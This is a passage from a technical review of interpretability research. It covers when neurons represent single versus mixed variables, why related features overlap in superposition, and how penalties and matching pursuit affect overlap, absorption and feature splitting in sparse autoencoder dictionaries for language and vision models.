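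Older evidence supports the second and third steps. In a 2012 study that Klindt and colleagues review, Murphy and others asked people to find the word that did not belong in a list of words that otherwise all activated the same unit. People were right 46% of the time for ordinary dense codes and 92% of the time for non-negative sparse codes of similar word data.

A purely additive code doesn't record which properties belong to the same object, a limitation that Klindt and colleagues list among the open problems for their account. The sum of "blue", "triangle", "red" and "square" is the same for a blue triangle and a red square as for a red triangle and a blue square. A network that distinguishes the two scenes needs something else, such as a feature for "blue triangle". A latent that tracked this feature would have nonlinear mixed selectivity for colour and shape, unless we count the combination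 as a single variable.

### Four theorems about mixed and pure neurons

The theorem behind the first step of that argument requires as many neurons as variables, which leaves out superposition. *Complete or Sparse* extends the theory to other cases. It considers a network with m neurons that learns to classify inputs generated from n hidden variables. The labels depend on these variables only through n′ independent linear combinations. Assuming that training finds the best possible solution, the paper proves four theorems:

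1. With enough neurons (m ≥ n′), the part of the activity that the classifier uses is a linear function of the variables.
2. With too few neurons (m < n′), the best activity is in general a nonlinear function of the variables, so no fixed set of directions describes it exactly.
3. With exactly enough neurons (m = n = n′), each neuron follows a single variable, provided that activity and variables are never negative and training favours low activity.
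4. If n′ is smaller than n, the network has enough neurons (m ≥ n′), at most k variables are active at once, and the matrix that forms the n′ combinations has a spark above 2k, then the activity determines all n variables.

The third theorem rests on the cost of mixing. A neuron with activity az₁ + bz₂ has a mean squared activity of

a²E[z₁²] + b²E[z₂²] + 2abE[z₁z₂]

None of these quantities is negative, so the last term increases the energy unless a or b is zero. The theorem also fixes the variance of the activity within each class, so the network cannot save energy by shrinking all of its activity.

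The fourth theorem is the one that allows overlap, because n directions in fewer than n dimensions cannot all be perpendicular. Together with the second theorem, it also limits when this kind of superposition can occur. A layer can hold more variables than it has neurons in a recoverable linear form, but only if the task doesn't depend on all of them separately. If the task depends on more independent combinations of them than there are neurons, the linear description no longer holds.

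### Tests on simulated and real systems

In simulations with five variables, networks recovered the variables up to a linear mixture almost perfectly. Neurons that followed single variables took much longer to emerge. With no penalty on large weights, only 3 of 10 networks came close to this one-to-one match within a million training steps, while all 10 did with the strongest penalty tested. The match also depended on the variables being non-negative. When the variables had random signs, the average correlation between neurons and their matching variables fell to 0.05.

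*Complete or Sparse* tests the fourth theorem with 16 variables and 8 neurons, with one to three variables active at a time. The directions are random, so their spark is almost certainly 9, which is enough to identify up to four active variables. By the Welch bound, at least one pair of directions must have a cosine of 0.26 or more in absolute value. Given the directions, a sparse search recovered the variables almost perfectly, whereas a linear decoder explained only about half of their variance. Learning the directions was harder. Dictionary learning reached an average correlation of about 0.86 with the true variables when one was active at a time, and did worse when more were active.

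The tests on real systems are less direct, because nobody knows the true variables. If two systems have recovered the same variables, a neuron that is easy to interpret in one should have a close match in the other. This held for all 12 comparisons between four vision networks, and more weakly for three small language models that processed single words. In macaque inferior temporal cortex, with 58 neurons recorded in one animal and 110 in another, the correlations between interpretability and quality of match were 0.158 and 0.135, and neither was statistically significant. Noise in the recordings could also produce a positive correlation, since a noisy neuron is harder both to interpret and to match.

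None of these real-world comparisons measures the angles between feature directions. They also don't establish whether natural images or text come from a sparse set of underlying variables, which *Complete or Sparse* identifies as the largest gap between the theory and real data.

### Why related features may lie close together

The theorems allow feature directions to overlap but don't explain why particular features do. Dictionaries for language models often have clusters of related elements, but if overlap only caused errors, a network should keep it as small as possible. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) attribute these clusters to features that tend to occur together.

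They study an autoencoder that compresses a list of feature values f and then reconstructs it, using the same directions for both steps. If wᵢ is the direction of feature i, its reconstruction is

f̂ᵢ = ReLU(‖wᵢ‖²fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ · wⱼ)fⱼ + bᵢ)

The first term is the signal, the sum is the interference from other features, and bᵢ is a learned offset. When features are rare and unrelated, the interference is noise that a negative offset followed by the ReLU can remove.

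When features are correlated, the interference can help. Suppose that two words always appear together and share a single dimension, each with a weight of 1/√2. With no offset, the reconstruction of the first word is

½f₁ + ½f₂ = f₁

so half of the correct answer comes from the other word. Prieto and colleagues call this *constructive interference*.

The same thing happens whenever the feature values vary in no more dimensions than the layer has. A linear autoencoder then reconstructs them perfectly by projecting them onto their principal components. If each feature is measured from its average, the signal ‖wᵢ‖²fᵢ and the interference must add up to fᵢ. The interference is therefore (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)fᵢ, which is proportional to the feature itself.

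This solution also needs smaller weights. The squared lengths of all its directions add up to m, the number of dimensions. In a network that filters out interference, each direction needs a length of about 1, so the total is roughly the number of features the network represents. *Weight decay*, a common penalty on the size of weights, therefore favours constructive interference, and a narrow layer does too.

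The same data can give feature directions positive, negative or no overlap, depending on the width of the layer. In a small experiment, Prieto and colleagues generated 12 features with a circular pattern of correlations, so that each was most strongly correlated with its neighbours. When the layer had fewer than six dimensions, the autoencoder arranged the feature directions in a circle. With six to ten, it placed features in opposite pairs and used the ReLU to remove the interference. With twelve, all the directions were perpendicular.

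### An experiment with 10,000 words

Prieto and colleagues tested this by training autoencoders on text from Wikipedia. They divided the text into about 1.8 million chunks and recorded which of 10,000 common words each chunk contained, so the features are known but their correlations come from real text.

With 200 dimensions, the directions formed clusters of related words, such as sports terms and proper names. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but returned with weight decay. The months formed a circle because January occurs more often with December and February than with August. "Christmas" lay near December, so December helped to reconstruct it when both words appeared. When a text listed all twelve months, their contributions nearly cancelled, because the cosines between one direction and twelve directions evenly spaced around a circle add up to zero.

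The words associated with the Beatles show that constructive interference and filtering can work together. The autoencoder barely reconstructed "Beatles" when given the word alone. In real text, its reconstruction explained more than half of the word's variance, and other words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the chunks containing "Beatles". The same pattern appears in a simple case where two words have the same direction, each with length 1, and the offset is −1. One word alone gives 1 − 1 = 0, but both together give 2 − 1 = 1. The offset prevents related words from triggering a false positive, but it also makes the autoencoder miss the word when it appears alone.

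Prieto and colleagues say that an overlapping feature is in *linear superposition* if a linear decoder can recover it, and in *nonlinear superposition* if only a nonlinear decoder can. In a model with 800 dimensions, the 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition and 4,073 others in nonlinear superposition. The remaining 5,400 or so presumably failed to reach the required accuracy with either decoder.

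These counts depend on a lenient threshold, which required a decoder to explain only half of a word's variance. In the earlier example of two features stored in one number, h = f₁ − f₂, the best linear decoder explains exactly half the variance, so it would barely pass. The months are far above the threshold, since a linear decoder explained 98% of their variance.

Constructive interference can explain overlap without mixed latents. If each latent follows one word, the latents for "December" and "Christmas" can both be pure and still have similar directions. But constructive interference predicts that features with similar directions tend to occur together, so it cannot explain overlap between latents whose activations are uncorrelated, as in Amil and colleagues' autoencoder. The experiment also used a network that only has to reproduce its input, whereas a language model has to predict the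 next word and may place features close together for other reasons.

### Structured directions without correlated features

Some directions are similar even though the corresponding inputs never occur together. Prieto and colleagues explain these cases by distinguishing *presence-coding* features, which record whether something is there, such as the word "cat", from *value-coding* features, which record a quantity, such as a latitude or an angle.

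They trained a small network to predict the direction of one US city from another, such as north-west. It learned a separate list of numbers, or embedding, for each of 1,000 cities. Each pair of cities appeared only once in the data, so no two cities were correlated. Nevertheless, the embeddings encoded the cities' locations. A linear decoder trained on some cities predicted the coordinates of others with an R² of 0.98, where 1 is perfect.

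A second network learned modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Its embeddings arranged the numbers in circles because the network added them using sines and cosines of angles. The researchers checked that the networks relied on these quantities by removing different parts of the embeddings and measuring accuracy.

| What remained of the embeddings | Accuracy on city directions | Accuracy on modular addition |
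|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97.9% | 100% |
| Only the value-coding directions | 93.2% | 94.0% |
| Everything except the value-coding directions | 22.4% | 3.1% |

The value-coding directions took up less than a tenth of the dimensions but accounted for most of the performance. Without them, accuracy on the cities was no better than guessing among four directions.

A dictionary with one latent per city would show the combination that Amil and colleagues found. No two latents would be active on the same embedding, but the latents for nearby cities would have similar directions. The similarity would come from the network, which places the cities on a map because the task requires their coordinates. The network represents two quantities, and the dictionary divides their range into 1,000 pieces, so this isn't superposition of 1,000 features. The hippocampal model may divide a range of neighbouring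 views in the same way.

Correlations between activations can help distinguish the two explanations. Overlap between features that often occur together fits constructive interference, while overlap between mutually exclusive features fits a value-coding feature. The second case needs a further test, such as the removal experiment, to show that the network uses the underlying quantity.

### From true directions to a fitted dictionary

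Researchers have only the dictionary's estimate of a trained language model's true directions. Barin-Pacela and colleagues distinguish finding the code when the dictionary is known from finding the dictionary itself, and the spark condition concerns only the first problem.

Experiments with known features separated errors in the encoder from errors in the learned dictionary. Sparse autoencoders trained on some combinations of features performed poorly on new ones. For example, the training data might contain the first feature with the second, and the second with the third, but never the first with the third. Replacing the encoder with a sparse search for each data point did not close the gap, but the same search with the true dictionary recovered the features almost perfectly. The main problem was the learned directions, many of which were substantially wrong. An older method of dictionary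 learning found better directions when there were few features, but it also failed when there were many.

Small errors in direction can create a large overlap. Suppose two true directions are perpendicular, and each fitted element tilts 15 degrees towards the other. Each element still has a cosine of 0.97 with its true direction, but the cosine between the two elements is 0.5. Such a tilt could arise if a latent absorbs part of another feature, or if tilting lowers the training loss.

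Unrelated errors instead shrink the cosine between two fitted elements. In a high-dimensional space, if each element tilts 45 degrees in its own random direction, the cosine falls to about half its true value, so a true cosine of 0.6 would appear as about 0.3. A fitted cosine can therefore be too high or too low, depending on whether the errors in the two elements are related.

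## The view that overlap is a fault of the dictionary

Suppose a network represents "red" and "square" along perpendicular directions. A sparse autoencoder trained on its activity may still learn a latent for red squares, whose dictionary element overlaps with both directions. Such a *composed latent* has nonlinear mixed selectivity because it responds only to the combination. Amil and colleagues treat mixed selectivity as a useful property of a code. Many researchers who fit dictionaries to language models instead regard composed latents as an error caused by the sparsity penalty, and some have changed the training objective to prevent them.

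### Why a sparsity penalty favours combinations

Let the orthogonal unit vectors a and b be the directions for "red" and "square", and let both features have the value 1, so that the data point is a + b. Two separate latents reconstruct it with activations of 1 each, which add up to 2. A composed latent with the element (a + b)/√2 reconstructs it just as well with a single activation of √2 ≈ 1.41, so the sparsity penalty is 29% lower. For k features, the sums are k and √k. Training also favors composed latents in autoencoders that keep only the largest few activations, because a composed latent takes up one place instead of two.

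The composed element has a cosine of 0.71 with both a and b, even though a and b are perpendicular.

A penalty on the sum of activations favors the composed latent even when the features differ in strength. If "red" has the value 3 and "square" the value 1, the activations of the separate latents add up to 4. The dictionary could instead use the composed latent at 1.41, which supplies one unit of each feature, and the latent for "red" at 2, for a total of 3.41. Both options use two latents, so a limit on the number of active latents does not favor the composed one here.

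A composed latent also takes up space in the dictionary, so it is worthwhile only if the combination is common. In *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, Demian Till argued that the sparsity penalty could lead autoencoders to represent common combinations instead of individual features, and might leave some rarer features without a latent.

For example, suppose every image shows one shape, a square or a circle, in one colour, red or blue. All features have the value 1 when present, and their directions are perpendicular. Four latents are enough to represent either each feature separately or each combination of shape and colour.

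| | One latent per colour and per shape | One latent per combination |
|---|---|---|
| Latents active on each image | 2 | 1 |
| Sum of activations | 2 | 1.41 |
| Latents that are ever active together | a colour and a shape | none |
| Cosine between elements | 0 | 0.5 if they share a colour or shape, otherwise 0 |

The composed latents have exclusive activations and overlapping elements, much like the latents in Amil and colleagues' autoencoder, whose penalty would favour them too.

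Composed latents become inefficient as the number of combinations grows. Ten colours and ten shapes need 20 separate latents but 100 composed ones. A dictionary trained without blue circles would also have no latent for them, even if it had latents for blue squares and red circles. This may be one reason the sparse autoencoders that Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested did poorly on new combinations of familiar features.

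### Tests with known features

Experiments on a very small network show that training a sparse autoencoder can produce composed latents. The network stored four features in a plane, with two "colours" at opposite ends of one axis and two "shapes" at opposite ends of the other. Every data point combined one colour with one shape. Sparse autoencoders trained on the network's activity mostly learned the diagonals, each combining a colour and a shape. In one set of five training runs, only one autoencoder learned any feature separately.

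In that set of runs, the colour and the shape always had equal strength, so every data point lay on a diagonal and the combinations were arguably the right features to learn. The autoencoders also learned the diagonals when the two strengths varied independently between 0 and 1, which is harder to defend. The data then fill a square evenly, and independent component analysis would recover the axes because the excess kurtosis is −1.2 along them and only −0.6 along the diagonals. But the activations add up to 1 on average for the axes and 0.94 for the diagonals, so the sparsity penalty favours the diagonals even though the data are enough to identify the separate features.

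Each feature in this experiment was present in half of all inputs, far more often than most features of text. The experiment shows that the penalty can produce composed latents, but not how common they are in a language model's dictionary.

Too tight a limit on the number of active latents has a related effect. *Sparse but Wrong* tests this with five perpendicular features, two of which are present on average. The first feature tends to occur with each of the other four. An autoencoder limited to two active latents learned all five directions, but one limited to an average of 1.8 did not, even though its training started from the correct solution. The latents for the other four features each mixed in part of the first feature's direction. When the correlations were negative, they mixed in that direction with a negative sign.

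Either way, the four elements overlap slightly. If each consists of its own feature plus 0.3 or −0.3 times the shared direction, the cosine between any two is 0.09/1.09 ≈ 0.08.

The incorrect dictionary also reconstructs the data better. In a larger test with 50 features, of which 11 were present on average, an autoencoder limited to five active latents had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary under the same limit. Lower reconstruction error at a given sparsity is therefore not evidence that a dictionary has found the right features.

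The average cosine between elements can help to find the right limit in these tests because the true features are perpendicular. If a language model's features overlap, the limit that gives the least overlap may not be the best one. *Sparse but Wrong* also measures how strongly the elements project onto typical inputs. For the language model Gemma 2 2B, the limit found with this second measure matched the one at which small sets of latents best identified known concepts. The paper concludes that most commonly used sparse autoencoders have too few active latents.

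### Penalties on overlapping elements

The most direct remedy is to penalise the overlap. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, added this term to the usual training loss:

γ · average over i of (max over j ≠ i of cos(dᵢ, dⱼ))²

It squares the cosine between each element and its nearest neighbour. Comparing all pairs among 65,536 elements at every step would be slow, so it randomly divides the elements into eight groups and looks for neighbours only within each group. Any given pair is in the same group about once every eight steps.

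On layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, the average cosine similarity between each latent and its nearest neighbour was 0.112 with the penalty and 0.354 in an otherwise similar autoencoder without it. The share of variance explained fell from 84.3% to 83.6%. The absorption rate, which measures how often a general latent fails to fire because a more specific one has taken over its direction, fell from 0.220 to 0.095. The results for Llama 3 8B were similar.

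The effect on practical tasks was mixed. One test measures how well switching off a few latents stops a classifier from relying on a misleading cue, such as gender when predicting someone's profession. With the penalty, the score rose from 0.308 to 0.322 for Gemma and from 0.103 to 0.151 for Llama. In experiments on layer 12 of Gemma, the penalty made little difference to how well small sets of latents identified concepts, or to how well researchers could change one attribute of a city without affecting others. If composed latents were a major obstacle to isolating concepts, one would expect larger gains on those two tests.

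Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, also took the activations into account. They proved that both a penalty on the sum of activations and a limit on their number favour merged latents over separate ones when reconstruction is equally good. Their remedy adds the term

(1/m) Σᵢ ρᵢ² (‖Zᵢ‖ + ‖Zⱼ‖)

where j is the nearest neighbour of element i, and ρᵢ is the cosine between them, or zero if the cosine is negative. Zᵢ is the list of latent i's activations on a batch of inputs, and ‖Zᵢ‖ is the length of that list.

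The lengths make the new penalty larger when one feature is divided between two latents. Suppose a feature has the value 1 on 100 inputs. If one latent represents it on all of them, the length is √100 = 10. If two latents each represent it on half of them, the lengths add up to 2√50 ≈ 14.1. The ordinary penalty is 100 in both cases. The factor ρᵢ² restricts the new penalty to latents with similar directions, so training can also reduce the penalty by making those directions less similar.

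This penalty would not remove absorption completely. In Jin and colleagues' simplified model, a specific latent takes over a share α of a general feature. Their derivation implies that the penalty is smallest at

α = 1/(1 + √(A/B))

where A is the general feature's total squared activation on inputs without the specific feature, and B is the total for the specific feature. In the dictionaries they measured, the median of A/B was about 82, so the penalty is smallest when the specific latent has taken over about a tenth of the general feature.

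Jin and colleagues compared several designs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents and about 100 active at a time. One was a *Matryoshka* autoencoder, which must also reconstruct the data using only its first few latents, so that those latents learn general features. The *composition score* in the table is the average cosine between each element and its nearest neighbour. The output score measures how well the reconstruction preserves the language model's predictions when it replaces the original activity, where 1 means no change. The last column shows results from the test with misleading cues.

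| Design | Composition score (lower is better) | Absorption (lower is better) | Output score (higher is better) | Misleading cues (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra penalty | 0.333 | 0.191 | 0.962 | 0.035 |
| Matryoshka | 0.187 | 0.036 | 0.960 | 0.117 |
| OrtSAE | 0.104 | 0.082 | 0.962 | 0.086 |
| C²R | 0.099 | 0.066 | 0.963 | 0.105 |

Both penalties clearly reduced absorption. The difference between them is less certain, since their 95% confidence intervals over five training runs overlap.

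### What the composition score measures

Jin and colleagues interpret a high composition score as a lack of atomicity, meaning that latents stand for combinations rather than single features. But an orthogonality penalty reduces almost exactly this score during training, so a lower score only confirms that the penalty worked. Citing it as evidence that the latents had become less composite would be circular.

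Random directions would also score well. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, 65,536 random directions would have a composition score of about 0.09, close to the scores of OrtSAE and C²R, even though they represent nothing. Reconstruction quality rules out a random dictionary, but it can't show whether the penalty moved each element towards a real feature or only away from its neighbour.

Korznikov and colleagues' count of new features has the same weakness. They call an element unique if its cosine with every element of another dictionary is below 0.2. By this measure, 9% of OrtSAE's elements were unique, compared with 1.5% of the ordinary autoencoder's. But an element could also count as unique because the penalty pushed it away from a genuine feature.

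The composition score and absorption can move in opposite directions. The Matryoshka autoencoder had a much higher composition score than OrtSAE but less than half as much absorption, and it did best on the test with misleading cues. Jin and colleagues also applied their penalty to all pairs of latents, not only to nearest neighbours. Absorption fell to 0.026, compared with 0.059 for the standard version in the same experiment, but the composition score rose to 0.566. Reconstruction got worse, so this isn't a better dictionary, but it shows that absorption can fall without overlap falling.

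Absorption is a more informative measure because it depends on whether a latent fires when it should. The standard test uses properties that researchers can check, such as the first letter of a word, so it covers only a small part of what a dictionary represents.

### Dictionaries of dictionary elements

A composed element should be easy to build from simpler ones. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested this by training a second sparse autoencoder on the dictionary elements (decoder columns) of the first. The elements often decomposed into parts that resembled latents from a smaller dictionary. In an example from earlier work by some of the same researchers, a latent for Einstein decomposed into "scientist", "German" and "famous person".

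Korznikov and colleagues also used this method to test their penalty. On layer 20 of Gemma, the second dictionary explained 49.0% of the variation among the elements without the penalty and 34.0% with it. This measure also depends only on the decoder directions, and nearly perpendicular elements are hard to build from a small shared set, so part of the fall follows directly from the penalty.

Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, turned the diagnosis into a training objective. The second autoencoder trains alongside the first, and the first receives a penalty for every element that the second can reconstruct well:

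pᵢ = exp(−‖dᵢ − d̂ᵢ‖²/σ²)

Here d̂ᵢ is the reconstruction of element dᵢ, and σ² sets how quickly the penalty falls as the error grows. For an element of length 1 and σ² = 1, the penalty is 1 if the reconstruction is perfect, 0.61 if half of the element's squared length is missing, and 0.37 if all of it is. Unlike OrtSAE's penalty, this one applies to an element that combines several others even if its cosine with each of them is modest.

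Levinson tested the method on GPT-2 large, with 20,480 latents in the first dictionary and 1,800 in the second. The average strength of correlation between latents, based on whether each was on or off, fell by 7.5%. This is interesting because changing the directions doesn't have to reduce correlations between activations. But the correlations were already tiny, at about 0.002, and Levinson chose the setting partly because it did best on this measure. Reconstruction error rose by 9.3%.

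A separate test supports the claim that the latents became easier to interpret. Given a description of a latent, a language model had to distinguish real examples of its activity from altered ones. The average score rose from 0.230 to 0.248 on a scale from −1 to 1. When Levinson matched each latent with its closest counterpart in the other dictionary, 51.6% of the pairs had a higher score with the new method, so the typical improvement was small.

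Levinson's examples are not composed latents like the one for red squares. In Gemma 2 9B, for instance, the ordinary dictionary had one latent for "cookies" in both the food and the web-browser sense, while the new one had a food latent and two browser latents. The original latent responded to either meaning alone, and the new latents are more specific. Breaking up a latent for red squares should instead produce more general latents for "red" and "square". Korznikov and colleagues give an example closer to this pattern, in which an ordinary latent for the word "Queen" is approximately the sum of an OrtSAE latent for "Queen" and another for royal titles.

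### Editing one feature at a time

A more practical argument against overlap is that it makes features hard to edit separately. If two elements have a cosine of 0.6 and a researcher adds 10 units of the first to an activation, the activation's inner product with the second rises by 6. In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) proved an upper bound on these side effects that increases with the average squared cosine between elements. Their proof assumes that the model measures each feature with an inner product, so it may not apply to a model that separates overlapping features nonlinearly.

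They then trained a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B with a penalty on the sum of squared inner products between different elements, computed on a random sample of 1,024 elements at each step. Unlike OrtSAE's penalty, this one applies to every overlapping pair in the sample, including pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. They froze the decoder, inserted the autoencoder in the middle of the language model, and fine-tuned the model on mathematical word problems.

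To test the result, Miller and colleagues found 12 latents for first names and swapped one for another while the model solved problems about people. The new name appeared in 74.9% of answers with the strongest penalty and in 62.2% without a penalty. Accuracy on the problems stayed about the same. In one case, they replaced the latent for "Mike" with one related to aquariums, and the model wrote about "Aquaman" but still got the right answer.

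This result isn't circular, because the outcome measured is the model's text, not the angle between elements. But the evidence on side effects is less consistent. Miller and colleagues measured how much of the original answer's wording survived an edit, with 1 meaning all of it. The score was 0.763 without a penalty, fell to 0.746 and 0.730 with the two weaker penalties, and rose to 0.773 with the strongest. Changing a name also shouldn't affect the arithmetic, so unchanged accuracy is a fairly easy test to pass.

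The language model adapted to the dictionary during fine-tuning, so the experiment shows that a model can work with nearly perpendicular features, which may make it easier to edit. The experiment doesn't show that the original model's features were perpendicular, or that the overlapping elements of an ordinary dictionary misrepresented them.

### When distinct features really overlap

A penalty on overlap can distort a correct dictionary. In the earlier example with two independent sources, only the overlapping directions gave each source its own latent. Forcing those directions to be perpendicular would create mixed selectivity instead of removing it.

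The penalties in OrtSAE and C²R are softer than this, and training balances them against reconstruction error. But related features are most at risk, because a network may place them close together, as with the words that help reconstruct one another in Prieto and colleagues' experiments. A penalty on decomposable elements has a similar problem. If a network arranges 1,000 cities by latitude and longitude, a small second dictionary could reconstruct the part of each city's element that encodes its location. The penalty would then discourage elements that accurately describe how the network represents those cities.

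Levinson's results are consistent with this concern. When the penalty was about three times stronger than in the best setting, reconstruction error rose by 13–20% and correlations between latents increased. Levinson suggests that too strong a penalty separates directions whose similarity reflects real structure in the data. Jin and colleagues also acknowledge that C²R may suppress distinct features with moderately similar directions.

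Calling overlap a fault also assumes that there is a set of basic features a better dictionary would find. *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions* reports that larger dictionaries for two embedding models recover a growing set of stable latents, as we would expect if basic features exist. But a common enough combination of features could also produce a stable latent, so stability alone doesn't distinguish a basic feature from a composed one.

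### Overlap among the elements in use

Overlap between two elements causes no interference on inputs that use only one of them, as long as the encoder activates the right one. A dictionary could therefore contain many similar elements and still describe each input with nearly perpendicular elements. Such a dictionary would get a poor composition score, because the score compares every element with its nearest neighbour even if the two are never active together.

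*Matching pursuit* is an older sparse-coding method that can produce dictionaries of this kind. It chooses latents one at a time:

1. Find the element with the largest inner product with the data point.
2. Set that latent's activation to the inner product, and subtract its contribution from the data point.
3. Repeat with what is left, called the *residual*.

Suppose a dictionary has the elements (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the data point is (1.2, 1.6), which is twice the second element. The inner products are 1.2 and 2, so an encoder that applied a ReLU to them directly would activate both latents. Matching pursuit selects the second element and subtracts 2 · (0.6, 0.8), which leaves a residual of zero, so the first latent stays inactive.

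*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) builds a sparse autoencoder around matching pursuit. One test used 20 known features arranged in a hierarchy of general and specific concepts, with overlap between specific features of the same kind. Ordinary autoencoders merged specific features with their general ones. A Matryoshka autoencoder kept the levels apart but learned a negative overlap between related specific features, which the true features didn't have. The matching pursuit autoencoder recovered both the hierarchy and the overlap, as long as the overlap wasn't too large.

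The paper then compares dictionaries for large vision models using the *Babel score*, which is the largest sum of absolute cosines between any one element and any r others. The matching pursuit dictionaries had higher Babel scores than ordinary ones, so their elements overlapped more overall. Among elements active on the same input, however, their scores were lower. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, found the same contrast with images of handwritten digits, using 1,000 elements and ten steps per image.

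Costa and colleagues attribute the difference to the encoder. An ordinary autoencoder selects all its latents in one step, which is guaranteed to work only if the elements overlap little, so training favours nearly perpendicular elements. On this account, some of the low overlap in ordinary dictionaries may come from the encoder's limitations rather than from the network under study.

The procedure doesn't guarantee that the chosen elements are perpendicular. After each step the residual is perpendicular to the element just chosen, but the next element chosen may still overlap with that one. For example, the data point (1.6, 0.8) is the sum of the two elements above, and its inner product with each is 1.6. If the method chooses (1, 0) first, the residual is (0, 0.8), and the next choice is (0.6, 0.8), whose cosine with the first is 0.6. The two activations are then 1.6 and 0.64 instead of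 1 and 1, so the method can get the activations wrong when overlapping features occur together. The low overlap among active elements is therefore an experimental finding about the trained dictionaries rather than a consequence of the procedure.

Active elements can also have low overlap and still be the wrong ones. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested several autoencoder designs on artificial data with 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, of which 34 were active on average. The features included hierarchies and correlations similar to those expected in language. Matching pursuit autoencoders reconstructed the data better by exploiting the small overlaps between unrelated features, without learning the true directions. Matryoshka autoencoders reconstructed the data less well but recovered the features best.

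This is strong evidence against judging matching pursuit by its reconstruction error, but the benchmark doesn't test the method on strongly overlapping features, which it was designed for and where it should have the greatest advantage. The average cosine between a true feature and its nearest neighbour was only about 0.15, roughly what random directions would give.

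## Does the overlap come from the network or from the training objective?

Dictionary elements may overlap because the network's feature directions do, or because training the dictionary makes its elements overlap even when the network's feature directions are perpendicular, as with the latent for red squares. One way to separate these causes is to calculate which angles the training objective permits for given activations, as Dorrell did for an idealised sparse autoencoder. The result explains why dictionaries split and absorb general concepts, but it barely restricts the angle between most pairs of rarely active latents.

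### A condition on optimal dictionaries

Dorrell keeps the standard training objective but lets the activations take whatever non-negative values minimise it, even if no simple encoder could compute them.

At a *local optimum*, no small change lowers the loss. Take two latents whose elements are at an angle θ, and write z̄₂ for the second latent's average activation. At any local optimum, −cos θ must lie between the smallest and largest values of

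z₂/z̄₂ − 1

on the data points where the first latent is off. This quantity is −1 when the second latent is off and positive when its activation is above average. The permitted angles therefore depend on how much the second latent varies while the first is off. The same must hold with the roles reversed.

The condition comes from a trade between the two latents. For a small number ε,

(z₁ − εz₂)d₁ + z₂(d₂ + εd₁) = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂

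so the first latent can hand over part of its work to the second without changing the reconstruction. The trade affects the average penalty in three ways:

- The first latent's average activation falls by εz̄₂.
- The second element's length becomes about 1 + ε cos θ. Restoring it to 1 raises the second latent's average activation by εz̄₂ cos θ.
- The first latent would become negative wherever it was off and the second was on. To prevent this, all its activations must rise by εM, where M is the second latent's largest activation while the first is off. The decoder offset can cancel the effect on the reconstruction.

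The trade lowers the penalty if z̄₂(1 − cos θ) is greater than M, so an optimum requires 1 − cos θ ≤ M/z̄₂. This is the upper limit in Dorrell's condition, and the opposite trade gives the lower one.

With more than two latents, the condition is stricter, and a set can fail it even if every pair passes. Each data point where a given latent is off gives a list of the values z_j/z̄_j − 1 for all latents j. The list of that latent's cosines, with their signs reversed, must be a weighted average of those lists with nonnegative weights.

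### Two latents that are on or off

Suppose the second latent is 1 on a fifth of the data, independently of the first, and 0 otherwise. Its average is 0.2, so z₂/z̄₂ − 1 is 4 when it is on and −1 when it is off. Since −cos θ is always between −1 and 1, every angle is possible.

If the second latent is on only when the first is on, it never varies while the first is off. The range then contains only −1, which requires cos θ = 1, so the two elements must be identical.

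| Second latent | Its range while the first is off | Permitted cosines |
|---|---|---|
| On for 20% of the data, independently | −1 to 4 | −1 to 1 |
| On for 80% of the data, independently | −1 to 0.25 | −0.25 to 1 |
| On only when the first is on | −1 | 1 |
| On for 80% of the data, including whenever the first is off | 0.25 | −0.25 |

Dorrell trained two-element dictionaries on similar data. Each latent followed one source when the condition held and mixed the sources when it failed.

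The condition therefore allows any angle between the features of two independent latents that are each on at most half the time. The objective does not favor changing that angle, whether the network stores the features with a cosine of 0.6 or perpendicular to each other.

The cosines between latents that are never active together can also vary considerably. If some inputs activate none of these latents, they pass with any set of non-negative cosines. So the combination Amil and colleagues reported, overlapping elements with exclusive activations, can be optimal under the standard objective, although their objective had a different penalty. But if every input activates exactly one of N equally common latents, each latent's cosines with the others must average −1/(N − 1), the same value that subtracting the average input gave in the earlier example.

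### Why general concepts split or develop gaps

Suppose a network represents "dog" and "labrador" along perpendicular directions, and a picture of a labrador activates both. A latent for "labrador" would then be on only when the latent for "dog" was also on. The condition requires the two latents to have identical dictionary elements, so the best dictionary cannot contain both in this form.

In the trade above, M is zero, so moving activation from "dog" to "labrador" always lowers the penalty. If both features have the value 1, the penalty keeps falling until the "dog" latent is inactive on labradors, which is called absorption. The "labrador" element is then the sum of two perpendicular directions, like the element for red squares, so its cosine with the "dog" element is 0.71. The arrangement is stable because the two latents are no longer active together.

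The dictionary could instead drop the general latent and have one latent per breed, which is called *feature splitting*. Bricken and colleagues found a single latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, in a smaller dictionary, and separate latents for kinds of base64 text, such as digits and letters, in a larger one. Dorrell treats absorption as a form of splitting in which one category is "none of the other subcategories".

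Shi and colleagues note that splitting a feature into finer latents can improve the training objective without recovering any additional features. If a dictionary has no latent that fires on all dogs, the network may therefore still represent dogs in general, and the finer latents are only weak evidence that the network uses the finer categories.

Shi and colleagues also point out that an earlier mathematical argument for absorption covers only one family of solutions with perpendicular features, so it does not establish that the best dictionary absorbs. Dorrell's condition applies at every angle and to every local optimum, but only for the idealised objective. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proves that a hierarchy of concepts can create *partial minima* with absorption. A partial minimum is a solution that training cannot improve by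 adjusting only one of two groups of parameters. For example, one latent might respond only to border collies and another to the remaining breeds. Training could settle at such a solution even if a better one exists.

Changing the dictionary's size replaces one distortion with another. Shi and colleagues describe *hedging*, in which a dictionary with too few latents merges correlated features because merging them reduces reconstruction error. Hedging is worse in narrower dictionaries, but in one set of experiments absorption increased with width, reaching an average rate of about 0.35.

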